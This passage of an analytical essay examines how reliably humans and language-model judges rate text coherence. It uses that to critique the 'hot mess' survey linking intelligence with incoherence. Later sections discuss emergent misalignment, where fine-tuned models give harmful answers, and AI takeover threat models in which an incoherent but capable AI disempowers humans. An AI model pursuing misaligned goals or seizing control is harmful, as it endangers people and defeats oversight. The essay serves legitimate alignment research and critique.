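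For a long time, researchers evaluated machine-written text using different lists of qualities. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues argued in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (2020) that the variety of methods and quality criteria made results hard to compare between papers. Two papers might both report reliable ratings of "coherence" but have measured different things.

Many later studies rely on *SummEval* (2020), a dataset of machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Krippendorff's alpha, which compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, was 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts. After the experts discussed their differences, their alpha rose to 0.71. The rise could mean that they cleared up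 misunderstandings or that some of them deferred to a more confident colleague.

The crowd workers initially agreed with one another slightly more than the experts did, but their scores barely correlated with the experts' scores. Experts, unlike crowd workers, gave summaries that contained errors lower scores for coherence, consistency and relevance. The crowd workers' scores were also similar across all four qualities. They may have based all four scores on one general impression of each summary, in which case their moderate agreement was about that impression rather than coherence.

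Agreement among the experts also depended on which quality they were rating. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports an alpha of 0.55 for coherence, and all three experts gave the same score to only 12% of the summaries. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports 0.80 for consistency, 0.59 for fluency and 0.40 for relevance. Raters can check a summary's facts against the article, but they have no similar reference for coherence.

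The same difference appears in *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), where three people scored summaries of customer reviews in two rounds.

| Quality | Alpha, round one | Alpha, round two |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the reviews | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Fluency | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Coverage of the main aspects | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Relevance | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Consistency of sentiment | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Specificity | 0.34 | 0.76 |
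| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.73 |

Agreement about coherence improved a lot, but less than agreement about specificity and sentiment, so coherence ended with the lowest agreement of the three. The raters mostly gave scores of 4 or 5. A narrow spread of scores lowers alpha, so some of the measured disagreement may reflect how similar the summaries were.

*LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) reports a similar improvement in agreement, from 0.70 to 0.86 overall, and attributes the lower initial agreement about coherence to the subjectivity of judging a narrative. It calls 0.70 "moderate" agreement, although it would be "substantial" by the labels in *One Prompt To Rule Them All*. It also concludes that the improvement validates its evaluation framework, but higher agreement does not show that the framework is valid.

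Longer texts are harder to rate. For *SNaC* (2022), three experienced crowd workers rated the overall coherence of 100 summaries of stories, each more than 500 words long, on a five-point scale. They agreed much less than raters of news summaries had in a similar set-up. A long summary might begin well, lose track of a character halfway through and recover by the end. Each rater then has to decide how much the bad stretch should affect a single score. Raters of an agent's behaviour over several years face the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

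Agreement may also depend on who the raters are. In *Aligning Human and Computational Coherence Evaluations*, Lim and Lauw (2024) asked 40 people in eight groups to judge whether the words in a list shared a topic, which is a simpler kind of coherence. Groups that reported better English tended to agree more. The raters in the 2023 survey of agents were all researchers in related fields, so differences in skill are less likely to explain their disagreement.

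### An attempt to reproduce coherence ratings

Repeating a study with a second group of raters is a stronger test of reliability than measuring agreement within one group. *A reproduction study of methods for evaluating dialogue system output* (Braggaar, Tomas and colleagues, 2022) repeated a 2019 experiment by Santhanam and Shaikh with new participants. Each participant read two turns of a conversation and judged four possible replies, three from AI models and one from a human, for readability and coherence.

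The experiment compared four ways of collecting these judgements, with about 40 people for each. One group rated the replies on a six-point scale, and another ranked them from best to worst. The other two groups gave each reply a number relative to a reference value, which was always 100 for one group and came from an automatic metric for the other. The table shows the consistency version of the intraclass correlation for coherence.

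| Method | Original study | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Relative to a reference of 100 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Relative to a computed reference | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Ranking from best to worst | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Santhanam and Shaikh concluded that the six-point scale was the least reliable method overall, but in the reproduction by Braggaar and colleagues it was the most reliable for coherence. They confirmed five of the eight original findings. The average coherence scores of individual replies were reproduced more closely, correlating at 0.61 to 0.82 between the two studies, depending on the method, compared with 0.39 to 0.64 for readability.

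The coefficients in the table seem to describe the reliability of a whole group's average rating, because they are much lower for small subgroups. On the six-point scale, the reproduction gives 0.93 for the 33 participants who worked faster than average and 0.74 for the nine who worked more slowly. A reliability of about 0.27 for a single rater would produce roughly these values and the 0.94 for all 42 participants. Two randomly chosen participants therefore agreed only weakly, even though the average across all 42 was very stable.

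This also affects one of the five confirmed findings, that faster raters agree more. On the six-point scale, most of the gap between 0.93 and 0.74 comes from group size. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* was the fifth in a series of similar reproduction exercises.

### Model judges that disagree with themselves

Panels of 40 people are expensive, and the older automatic measures are poor substitutes. In the reproduction, the correlation between an automatic coherence measure and the human ratings was between −0.05 and 0.06. Many researchers now use a language model, called a model judge, to score texts in place of a human rater. Researchers can easily check whether a model judge scores consistently by having it score the same text many times.

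Haldar and Hockenmaier had three models judge the same texts three times each with identical instructions. In the SummaC benchmark, the judges decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its source. In MT-Bench, they chose the better of two conversations or declared a tie. The table gives the alpha between each judge's runs and its balanced accuracy on SummaC, where guessing would score 50%.

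| Judge | Self-agreement, SummaC | Self-agreement, MT-Bench | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons. Adding worked examples to the prompt or telling the models to reason step by step did not make them more consistent. These are open models from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones did better, so current models may well be more consistent.

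A language model's scores for the same text vary between runs because it normally picks each word at random from a set of likely ones. With sampling turned off, it always picks the most likely word, so the same text should always receive the same score. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning sampling off makes the judges less accurate. However, accuracy fell by at most 0.7 percentage points from a typical single run, which is no more than one standard deviation between runs for any of the three models. A judge without sampling also cannot benefit from a majority vote, which is a larger loss because voting added between 1.2 and 2.5 points.

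On SummEval, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 repeated their coherence scores quite consistently, but all three judges had low self-agreement on fluency. Haldar and Hockenmaier note that the judges agree with themselves more than human raters agree with one another. This compares one judge's repeated scores with the scores of different people, so it doesn't show that the judges are more reliable than people. A fair comparison would require the same people to rate the same summaries twice, but SummEval contains no such data.

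### Changing the grading scale

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing the scale changes the judgements or only the size of the numbers, using six models and scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. All three scales allowed fractions, so a judge could express the same distinctions on any of them.

After the researchers converted each model's scores to a common range, the intraclass correlation between scales averaged about 0.94 for judgements of how similar two sentences are. For SummEval summaries, it averaged 0.79 between the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, and 0.77 between 0–5 and 0–100. The scores would agree almost perfectly if the scale made no difference, but some of the disagreement would probably have appeared even if the models had used the same scale twice, because they sampled their answers.

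Twelve graduate students also scored 25 of the summaries for overall quality, with coherence as one of four criteria. They did this on every scale, in sessions about a week or more apart. Li and colleagues compared the students' average score for each summary with the models' average.

| | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between human and model averages | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Reliability of the human panel | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
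| Reliability of the model panel | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Li and colleagues recommend the 0–5 scale, which also gave the best agreement when they pooled all six benchmarks. For summaries, its advantage over 0–100 is tiny, and 25 summaries are too few to establish it. It is also unclear why 0–10 should be worse than both a shorter and a longer scale. On MT-Bench, 0–10 gave the best agreement. The safer conclusion is that researchers shouldn't compare agreement figures from studies with different scales as if the scale made no difference.

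The difference between the panels is much larger. Reliabilities for panels of twelve students and six models are not directly comparable, but on the 0–5 scale they convert to about 0.53 for one student and 0.18 for one model. This coefficient counts it as disagreement when one rater gives higher scores overall, so some models may have ranked the summaries similarly despite scoring them differently. Even so, replacing one model judge with another could change a summary's score considerably.

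Pooling the benchmarks hides this problem. The model panel's reliability on the 0–5 scale was 0.94 across all six tasks, because the models agreed closely on tasks such as detecting toxic text. Li and colleagues call this a "reliability illusion".

### Why a consistent judge may still be wrong

Turning off sampling makes a language model's ratings of coherence repeatable, but it does not make them more valid. Scoring summaries by their word count would also be perfectly repeatable, even though word count does not measure coherence.

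In a real example, Elangovan and colleagues compared three model judges' coherence scores on SummEval with the experts' scores, using the median when a summary had several scores. They also looked separately at the summaries on which all three experts agreed (12% of the total) and those on which the experts were most divided (21%). All values in the table are alphas.

| | With itself | With experts, all summaries | With experts, experts unanimous | With experts, experts most divided |
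|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval (based on GPT-4) | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Experts with one another | | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

Claude 3 Sonnet had the highest self-agreement and the lowest agreement with the experts. Elangovan and colleagues did not tune the prompt for each model, so this is weak evidence about which model makes the best judge, but it does show that a model's consistency is a poor guide to its agreement with people.

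### Comparisons with a noisy human average

Researchers usually validate a model judge by comparing its scores with an average of human scores. If the human raters disagreed among themselves, low agreement between the judge and the average could mean that the judge is inaccurate or that the average is unreliable.

High agreement between an automated judge and people can also mislead. Suppose two people disagree about whether to label a text coherent or incoherent. A coin toss will match a randomly chosen one of them half the time. In a dataset full of such texts, the coin would agree with people more often than people agree with one another. Its weakness would show only on texts that both people labeled the same way. Elangovan and colleagues found this pattern when they simulated a judge that assigns labels at random.

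Their results for coherence look similar. On the summaries that most divided the experts, G-Eval and Mistral agreed with the median expert score better than the experts agreed with one another. This is partly because selecting summaries on which experts disagree guarantees low agreement between experts. The judges' results on the unanimous summaries are more informative. If noisy expert scores were the main reason for low agreement, the judges should have done much better on these summaries, but alpha stayed the same or fell.

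All three judges had higher rank correlations with the experts on the unanimous summaries than on all summaries. Mistral's rose from 0.56 to 0.62. The judges could therefore order the unanimous summaries a little better, but their scores differed from the experts' scores. Mistral never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although the experts' median score was 5 for over 24% of the summaries. Experts agreed most often at the extremes of the scale, so a judge that avoids the extremes will do badly on the clearest cases.

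An average also does not show how much the human scores varied. Elangovan and colleagues therefore suggest grouping texts by their median human score and measuring the distance between the distributions of human scores and the judge's scores in each group. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For coherence, it was 0.36 for Mistral, 0.39 for G-Eval and 0.51 for Claude. They acknowledge that this method can miss errors on individual texts. For example, a judge could swap the scores of two texts in the same group without changing the distance.

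People and models may also agree because they share a bias. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which model judges favoured longer answers and put style ahead of factual accuracy. Human raters in a hurry might do the same.

### Coherence as a filter in alignment research

Some alignment researchers use coherence scores to decide which answers to analyse. Emergent misalignment occurs when a language model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) used a language model to score answers for coherence and excluded those below a cut-off. This is sensible because training can damage a model's ability to write, and a garbled sentence that mentions violence is poor evidence of a harmful aim.

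A filter like this only requires a judge to separate readable answers from garbled ones, while SummEval requires finer distinctions, such as between a 3 and a 4. Raters usually agree better when the differences are large, so the low agreement on summaries is weak evidence against the filter. But a judge that is reliable on obvious cases may still be inconsistent near the cut-off, where its score determines whether an answer is counted.

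An invented example shows how much the filter can change the measured rate of harmful answers. A model gives 100 answers, of which 30 are garbled and 14 of the other 70 are harmful. After the filter removes the garbled answers, the rate is 20%. But if half of the harmful answers are well written but bizarre, and the judge mistakes these for incoherent, the filter removes those seven as well, and the rate drops to 7 out of 63, or 11%.

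The filter can also change which of two models looks worse. Suppose a second model gives five garbled answers and 15 harmful ones. Its rate of harmful answers is 16% among readable answers, lower than the first model's 20%, but 15% among all answers, higher than the first model's 14%. Both ways of counting are valid. The rate among readable answers measures how often the model is harmful when it makes sense, and the rate among all answers measures how often a user would encounter a harmful answer.

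A high coherence score in this kind of study means that an answer is readable, not that the model has consistent goals. A model might answer a question helpfully on the first attempt and harmfully on the second. Both answers would pass the filter if they were in flawless English, although a rater in Sohl-Dickstein's survey could reasonably call the model a "hot mess".

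## What low agreement does to a conclusion

Sohl-Dickstein's argument from the 2023 survey to AI risk has four steps:

1. The average of the six raters' ranks estimates how coherent each entity is.
2. The error bars on these averages are smaller than the effect, so the downward slope is robust to the raters' disagreement.
3. More intelligent entities are therefore less coherent.
4. A superintelligent AI is therefore unlikely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

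The raters' disagreement casts doubt on the averages and everything that depends on them. It does not refute the argument by itself, because six people can disagree a great deal and still produce a useful average.

### How averaging removes random error

Suppose that each rater's score for an entity is its true value plus a random error, and that different raters' errors are unrelated. The errors then partly cancel in the average. If $\rho$ is the reliability of a single rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ raters:

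$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The average version of the intraclass correlation is higher than the single-rater version because averaging over raters reduces the error variance. With a single-rater reliability of 0.2, a fifth of the variance in one rater's scores comes from differences between the entities, so an entity variance of 1 implies an error variance of 4. Averaging over six raters cuts the error variance to 4/6, or 0.67, and leaves the entity variance at 1. The reliability therefore rises to 1/1.67, or 0.6.

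An experiment at the University of Melbourne shows how well this works with real ratings. Fifteen people scored the quality of reasoning in 64 reports on made-up problems like those spy agencies analyse. They used a rubric (written criteria defining each score) that US intelligence agencies apply to their own reports. The raters were humanities graduates with experience of marking essays. They first spent two hours discussing sample reports until they seemed to agree on how to apply the criteria.

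Even so, the intraclass correlation for one rater was only 0.37. The table compares the reliability the researchers found for groups of raters with the reliability the Spearman–Brown formula predicts from that figure.

| Raters averaged | Reliability found | Reliability predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The researchers advised against trusting a single assessor and recommended groups of at least three. Sohl-Dickstein's raters had no rubric or training, so they may well have been less reliable individually, but six of them could still have produced fairly stable averages.

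The experiment also shows how much one unclear question can lower reliability. The raters agreed very poorly on whether a report made good use of visual information. When the researchers dropped that criterion, the reliability of three raters rose from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters would have raised it. In a discussion afterwards, raters complained that some criteria covered several things at once. The rubric also did not tell them how much each criterion should count, so they may have weighted the criteria differently. The coherence question in the 2023 survey likewise covered several things at once without telling raters how much each should count.

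### Why random error makes a correlation look weaker

Random error also weakens correlations, which statisticians call attenuation. If the errors in the intelligence ratings are unrelated to those in the coherence ratings, they don't make the two sets of ratings rise or fall together. They do make each set more spread out. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about estimates of AI models' abilities, which vary more than the true abilities because estimation error adds to the differences between models. A correlation is the covariance of two measures divided by the product of their standard deviations, so a larger spread with the same covariance gives a smaller correlation:

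$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_I\,\rho_C}$$

Here $\rho_I$ and $\rho_C$ are the reliabilities of the averaged intelligence and coherence ratings.

Suppose one intelligence rater has a reliability of 0.8 and one coherence rater has a reliability of 0.2. The average of five intelligence raters then has a reliability of 0.95, and the average of six coherence raters has a reliability of 0.6. If the averaged ratings correlate at −0.6, the correlation between the true values is −0.6/√(0.95 × 0.6), or about −0.79.

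There is a good defence of the survey. If the rankings still slope clearly downwards despite a lot of random error from the raters' disagreement, the true slope is probably steeper than the one Sohl-Dickstein found. He also used separate groups of raters, which makes the assumption of unrelated errors more plausible.

The size of the correction is uncertain because a reliability estimate based on six raters is imprecise. The corrected correlation would be −0.69 if the single-rater reliability for coherence were 0.4 instead of 0.2, and −0.97 if it were 0.1. But under the formula's assumptions, the correction always strengthens the correlation without changing its sign.

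### When raters apply different concepts

Under this defence, every departure from the average counts as an error. That is reasonable when a rater misjudges how coherent a dog is, but not when the rater means something else by "coherent". The invented rankings of five entities by raters A, B and C show what can happen when raters use the word differently. The first column of numbers ranks the entities by their average intelligence rank, and in every column 5 means the most intelligent or the most coherent.

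| Entity | Intelligence | Coherence: A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.67 |
| Ant | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.00 |
| Dog | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.33 |
| Language model | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Corporation | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3.00 |
| Rank correlation with intelligence | | −0.9 | +1.0 | −0.8 | −0.67 |

The averages support the hot mess theory, with a correlation of −0.67, and the rankings by A and C support it even more strongly. B's ranking contradicts it, because B puts the entities in exactly the same order for coherence as for intelligence. Perhaps A and C judge by simplicity and B by absolute coherence, in which case there are two true correlations, one for each meaning of coherence.

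The correlation between the averages is −0.67 mostly because two of the three raters share one reading. Replacing C with a second person who thinks like B would change it to +0.97, even though the five entities are the same.

A larger panel does not solve this problem. Suppose that a proportion $p$ of all possible raters rank coherence in exactly the reverse order of intelligence, and the rest rank it in the same order. With $n$ entities, the one in place $i$ for intelligence gets an average coherence rank of

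$$p(n+1-i) + (1-p)i = p(n+1) + (1-2p)i$$

If $p$ is 0.6, this average falls steadily as intelligence rises. With enough raters, the correlation is −1, even though 40% of the raters would say it is +1.

The average rating also becomes highly reliable as the panel grows. Two random raters from this population have an average correlation of only $(1-2p)^2 = 0.04$. But by the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of 100 raters has a reliability of 0.81, and the average of 500 has 0.95, because large panels contain nearly the same mixture of opinions.

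With six raters, the proportions depend heavily on luck. Six people drawn at random from the same population would produce a downward slope 54% of the time and an upward slope 18% of the time. The remaining 28% of the time, they would split three to three and produce no slope.

Stanford AIMS Lab says the purpose of reliability calculations is to generalise from the items, judges and occasions in a test to all those a researcher might have used. In a rating study, these include every rater the researcher could have asked, so the average rating measures coherence in a particular sense only if nearly all of those raters have that sense in mind.

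The real raters probably didn't split into two groups with opposite senses of coherence, since many senses of the word are related. A mixture of related senses weakens a conclusion much less than a mixture of opposite ones. If all six of Sohl-Dickstein's raters had individually ranked more intelligent entities as less coherent, their different interpretations of coherence would affect only the strength of the correlation.

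Readers can check this by computing six correlations from the published rankings, one between each coherence rater's ranking and the averaged intelligence ranking. If all six were negative, the objection about mixed concepts would be much weaker. If two were positive, the average would hide a disagreement among the raters about the theory that the survey tests.

### Errors that all the raters share

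Six negative correlations would still not show that the theory is true, because all the raters could make the same mistake. For example, they might all underrate crows because a crow's actions are harder to understand than a sea anemone's.

Suppose that true coherence and intelligence are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. Each rater's coherence score is the entity's true coherence, minus half its intelligence, plus an independent random error with a variance of 4. If intelligence is measured without error, its correlation with the average coherence score from six raters is −0.36. As the number of raters grows, the random error averages out and the correlation approaches −0.45. Adding raters therefore moves the correlation further from its true value of zero.

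The correction for attenuation correctly removes the random error, which changes the correlation from −0.36 to −0.45, but all of the remaining correlation comes from the shared bias. The bias also raises the reliability of a single rater from 0.20 to 0.24, because it adds to the differences between entities that all raters agree on.

Critics of the 2023 post proposed other biases of this kind. One suggested that people judge an entity by what it does in the places where they expect to find it, and that more intelligent entities seem less consistent because they live in more varied environments and so behave in more varied ways. Another critic replied that amoebas live almost everywhere humans do, and that ants live in a much wider range of places than sloths. This critic thought the variety comes from the behaviour itself, which is complex because complexity gives an animal more power over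 its surroundings. Under either explanation, an intelligent entity could pursue its goals well and still seem inconsistent.

Using separate groups of raters does not prevent this kind of bias, because the coherence raters could find a crow's behaviour puzzling without thinking about its intelligence. Precise instructions might help a little, but raters cannot judge how well a crow pursues its goal if they cannot tell what the goal is.

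The intelligence raters may have shared a bias too, despite their high agreement. By one reader's count of the published data, only two of the five ranked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, above an oak tree. The other three rankings are defensible, since trees respond to their surroundings in complicated ways, but most people who have used a language model would find them odd. A low opinion of all machines would distort comparisons between models and living creatures, but not the slope among the models.

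### How the choice of entities can create a correlation

The list of entities can produce a downward slope even if the raters make no errors. A critic of the 2023 post pointed out that people tend to name organisations they have heard of, and an organisation is more likely to be well known if it is intelligent, coherent or both.

Suppose that organisations can be intelligent or not and coherent or not, and that all four combinations are equally common, so intelligence and coherence are unrelated. Organisations with neither quality fail before many people hear of them, so a person listing organisations names equal numbers of the other three kinds. Only half of the intelligent organisations on the list are coherent, but all of the unintelligent ones are, because coherence is the only reason they survived. The correlation between intelligence and coherence on the list is therefore −0.5.

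The same could be true of AI models, since Sohl-Dickstein asked for well-known ones, and a model can become well known because it is unusually capable or because it does one thing dependably. The critic acknowledged that this is much less plausible for animals and plants. A biologist can think of an oak tree without it having succeeded at anything unusual.

Selection therefore can't easily explain the slope in all three groups. But the three slopes strongly support a general law only if they have the same cause. Selection could produce the slope among organisations, puzzling behaviour could produce it among animals, and the hot mess theory could still be right about AI models.

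### Error bars and the slope

Each of Sohl-Dickstein's error bars shows the standard error of one entity's average rank, which is the standard deviation of the raters' ranks divided by the square root of the number of raters. The bars don't show how much the correlation would vary with different raters or entities.

How far a rater departs from the average on one entity is related to how far they depart on others. In the invented table, the thermostat's average coherence is 1.67 ranks above the language model's, with standard errors of 1.33 for the thermostat and 1.00 for the language model. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the gap would be 1.67. But rater B lowers the thermostat's average and raises the language model's, so the standard error of the gap is 2.33, which is 40% larger. Someone who looks only at the separate error bars will underestimate how much the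 slope depends on a few raters.

Error bars can also be small when raters are deeply split. If ten copies each of raters A, B and C rank the entities, the standard errors shrink to about 0.35 for the thermostat and 0.26 for the language model, making the gap of 1.67 much larger than the error bars. The correlation between the averages is still −0.67, and the rankings of ten of the 30 raters still show a perfect correlation in the opposite direction.

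The choice of entities adds uncertainty that the error bars don't include. Removing the thermostat from the invented table weakens the correlation from −0.67 to −0.32. Sohl-Dickstein's list had 60 entities, so no single one can affect the correlation as much, but each of his separate plots contains only some of them. Another person asked to list non-human organisms might have included more insects and fewer mammals.

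A better test is bootstrapping. A researcher draws a new panel from the existing raters, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculates the correlation. The researcher repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three people with replacement from the three coherence raters, A, B and C. Twenty give a negative correlation, from −0.41 to −0.9, and the other seven give a positive one, from 0.87 to 1. The sign of the correlation is therefore quite uncertain, which the single figure of −0.67 does not show.

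For the 2023 survey, each round of resampling would draw five intelligence raters, six coherence raters and a new list of entities. It would make sense to draw the entities separately within each group, since living creatures, organisations and AI models are offset from one another. If almost all the rounds produced a downward slope, the slope would probably not be due to chance in who answered or which entities were on the list.

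A result that held up under resampling would support the survey more than the error bars do. But resampling only reuses existing answers, so it can't correct a bias that all six raters share or add an interpretation of the question that none of them had. All the raters came from Sohl-Dickstein's peer group, and people with other backgrounds may understand coherence differently.

### From coherence to AI risk

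Even if every rater had agreed and been correct, and more intelligent entities really were less coherent, the conclusion about superintelligent AI would not follow without further assumptions.

One assumption is that the trend continues beyond the entities on the list. The reader who counted the rankings of GPT-3 thought that the humans alone offered little support for the theory. This is an impression from a plot, and the post has no separate plot for humans. The list also left out people of below median intelligence, which makes any trend harder to see. But if the slope does flatten towards the human end, extending it to superintelligence is much riskier. The same reader expected coherence to increase only at fairly high levels of intelligence. This may be true, but no survey of existing entities could settle it, so it is very hard to test.

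A more basic objection is that an agent can be dangerous without being very coherent. One critic rewrote Sohl-Dickstein's argument from the point of view of amoebas who worry that humans will destroy them in pursuit of clean food factories. A survey finds that humans are less coherent than amoebas, so the amoebas conclude that they have little to fear. But humans constantly kill amoebas, often without noticing, when they pour bleach down a drain.

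The same critic pointed out that the US Congress, which ranked near the bottom for coherence, still passes laws that bind people who are more coherent. Other critics argued that human levels of coherence would be enough for an AI takeover, and denied that most work on AI risk assumes more than that.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that if the survey shows anything interesting, it is that coherence as the raters understood it is unrelated to an agent's ability to harm others. A commenter on the post describes two agents, the first more intelligent but less coherent than the second. If the difference in intelligence is large enough, the first can permanently disempower the second. The first agent could work on becoming more coherent, but it may gain more by using its existing abilities.

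A more modest version of the safety argument is that incoherence makes a powerful agent somewhat less dangerous than its power alone would suggest. This is plausible because a secret plan to seize power may need hundreds of steps, and an agent that keeps forgetting its goal is less likely to complete them. But how much safety this provides depends on how quickly coherence declines, which rankings do not measure.

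Sohl-Dickstein's rough formula illustrates the difficulty. It defines effective capability as total capability times the coherent fraction. The table compares two hypothetical worlds in which coherence falls as capability rises.

| Total capability | Coherent fraction, slow decline | Effective capability | Coherent fraction, fast decline | Effective capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
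| 10 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 70 | 0.007 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 600 | 0.0006 | 0.6 |

The most capable entity is by far the most effective if the coherent fraction declines slowly as capability rises, but the least effective if it declines quickly. Perfect raters would rank the four entities identically in both cases, and the correlation between capability and coherence would be −1 in each. Under this formula, effective capability falls only if the coherent fraction more than halves each time total capability doubles, and no ranking can show whether it does.

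An estimate of an AI's power based on what it achieves may already reflect its incoherence. A model that loses track of its goal halfway through a task fails the task and gets a lower score. Lowering the estimate again for incoherence would count the same weakness twice.

Developers also have a strong reason to prevent the fast decline. Customers pay for systems that finish their work, so training and competition favour a high value of intelligence multiplied by coherence, not intelligence alone. One critic suggested replacing "intelligence" with this product throughout the classic arguments about AI risk, and thought the arguments would still hold. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* similarly observes that the industry wants systems that can stay on a problem through long chains of reasoning, and often measures this ability. Developers may not succeed, but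 they are unlikely to accept a trend that makes their systems useless.

Sohl-Dickstein anticipated part of this objection when he proposed his formula, and answered that researchers can and should measure effective capability in experiments. He also never claimed that incoherent AI is harmless, and later said on Twitter that it was worryingly plausible that people could lose control of a collection of hot messes. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up much of the reassurance. The remaining argument suggests that one particular route to catastrophe is less likely, but has little bearing on the total risk.

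Hägele and colleagues draw a similar conclusion in their 2026 paper, where they suggest that future AIs will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. They rely mainly on experiments and use the survey as supporting evidence. In reply to the online critique, one of them agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The current blog post describes the results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures, which is a little more cautious than "evidence", the wording quoted in the critique.

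The conclusion also has a large exception. In the blog post, Hägele and colleagues say that the consistent pursuit of badly chosen goals remains a problem if developers trained the AI to pursue them. In the paper, they worry that when the training goal is badly specified, this kind of error would dominate as models become more capable and their other errors shrink. The exception seems to cover the paperclip maximiser that Sohl-Dickstein used to introduce the risk in 2023, since that AI pursues the goal its owner gave it.

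## Replacing ratings of coherence with a measurement of behaviour

Researchers who distrust ratings of coherence can measure entities' behaviour instead. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) thought this would be even better than an improved survey, and he suggested objective proxies for both intelligence and coherence. Hägele and colleagues (2026) measured one aspect of coherence in language models. Their results don't depend on raters' ideas of coherence, but they still had to choose which behaviour to measure, so the validity of the measure is still open to question.

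### The stand-ins proposed in 2023

Sohl-Dickstein proposed measuring intelligence with a different quantity for each kind of entity. Researchers could rank AI models by their number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or by the computation used to train them. They could rank people by IQ, and other animals by encephalisation quotient, which compares the size of an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. Each quantity works only within its own category, since nobody can convert an IQ into a parameter count. Model size is also less informative when comparing models from different generations, because a small recent model can outperform a much larger old one.

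Coherence is harder to measure, and Sohl-Dickstein thought finding good measures of it would itself be a major research contribution. For AI models that do the same kind of task, he suggested measuring robustness, or how little a model's performance changes when a researcher slightly alters the task or retrains the model from a different random starting point. For living things and organisations, he suggested picking a resource that limits them, such as food, sunlight or nitrogen for an organism and money or staff for a company. Their incoherence is then the share of that resource they spend on activities not directly linked to survival and reproduction, or to the organisation's mission.

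Suppose a charity's staff spend 60% of their time on its mission, 30% on fundraising and 10% on internal disputes. Its incoherence is 10% if fundraising counts as part of the mission and 40% if it doesn't. A second charity is funded by an endowment, and its staff spend 80% of their time on the mission and 20% on disputes. Its incoherence is 20% either way, so the rule about fundraising decides which charity is more coherent. Sohl-Dickstein listed fundraising among the cases without a clear answer, along with play and sexual display in animals. He hoped the effect would be large enough to appear whichever choices researchers made, and wanted them to test whether it does.

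Raters have to make similar choices, but they do so without stating them. A researcher who measures time or money has to write the rule down, so readers who disagree with it can redo the calculation.

The two stand-ins for coherence, consistency and efficiency, also measure different things. A company that wastes half its budget in exactly the same way every year is very consistent but very inefficient. Hägele and colleagues chose to measure consistency.

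### How error-incoherence is calculated

Hägele and colleagues give a model the same question at least 30 times and compare its answers with the correct one. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct answer. Variance is how widely the answers scatter around that average.

Let $y$ be the correct answer, written as a list with a 1 for the right option and a 0 for each of the others. Let $f$ be the model's answer on one attempt, written in the same way or as probabilities, and let $\bar f$ be the average over all attempts. Then

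$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f\|^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\|y-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|f-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

Error-incoherence is the total variance over all questions divided by the total error:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

The value is 0 when the model repeats the same errors on every attempt, and 1 when its average answer is correct and all of its error comes from scatter across attempts. The main results for multiple-choice questions use a version based on the logarithms of the probabilities, but Hägele and colleagues found similar patterns with the squared version above. For programming tasks, $f$ records which automatic tests the model's code passes, and $y$ is a pass on all of them.

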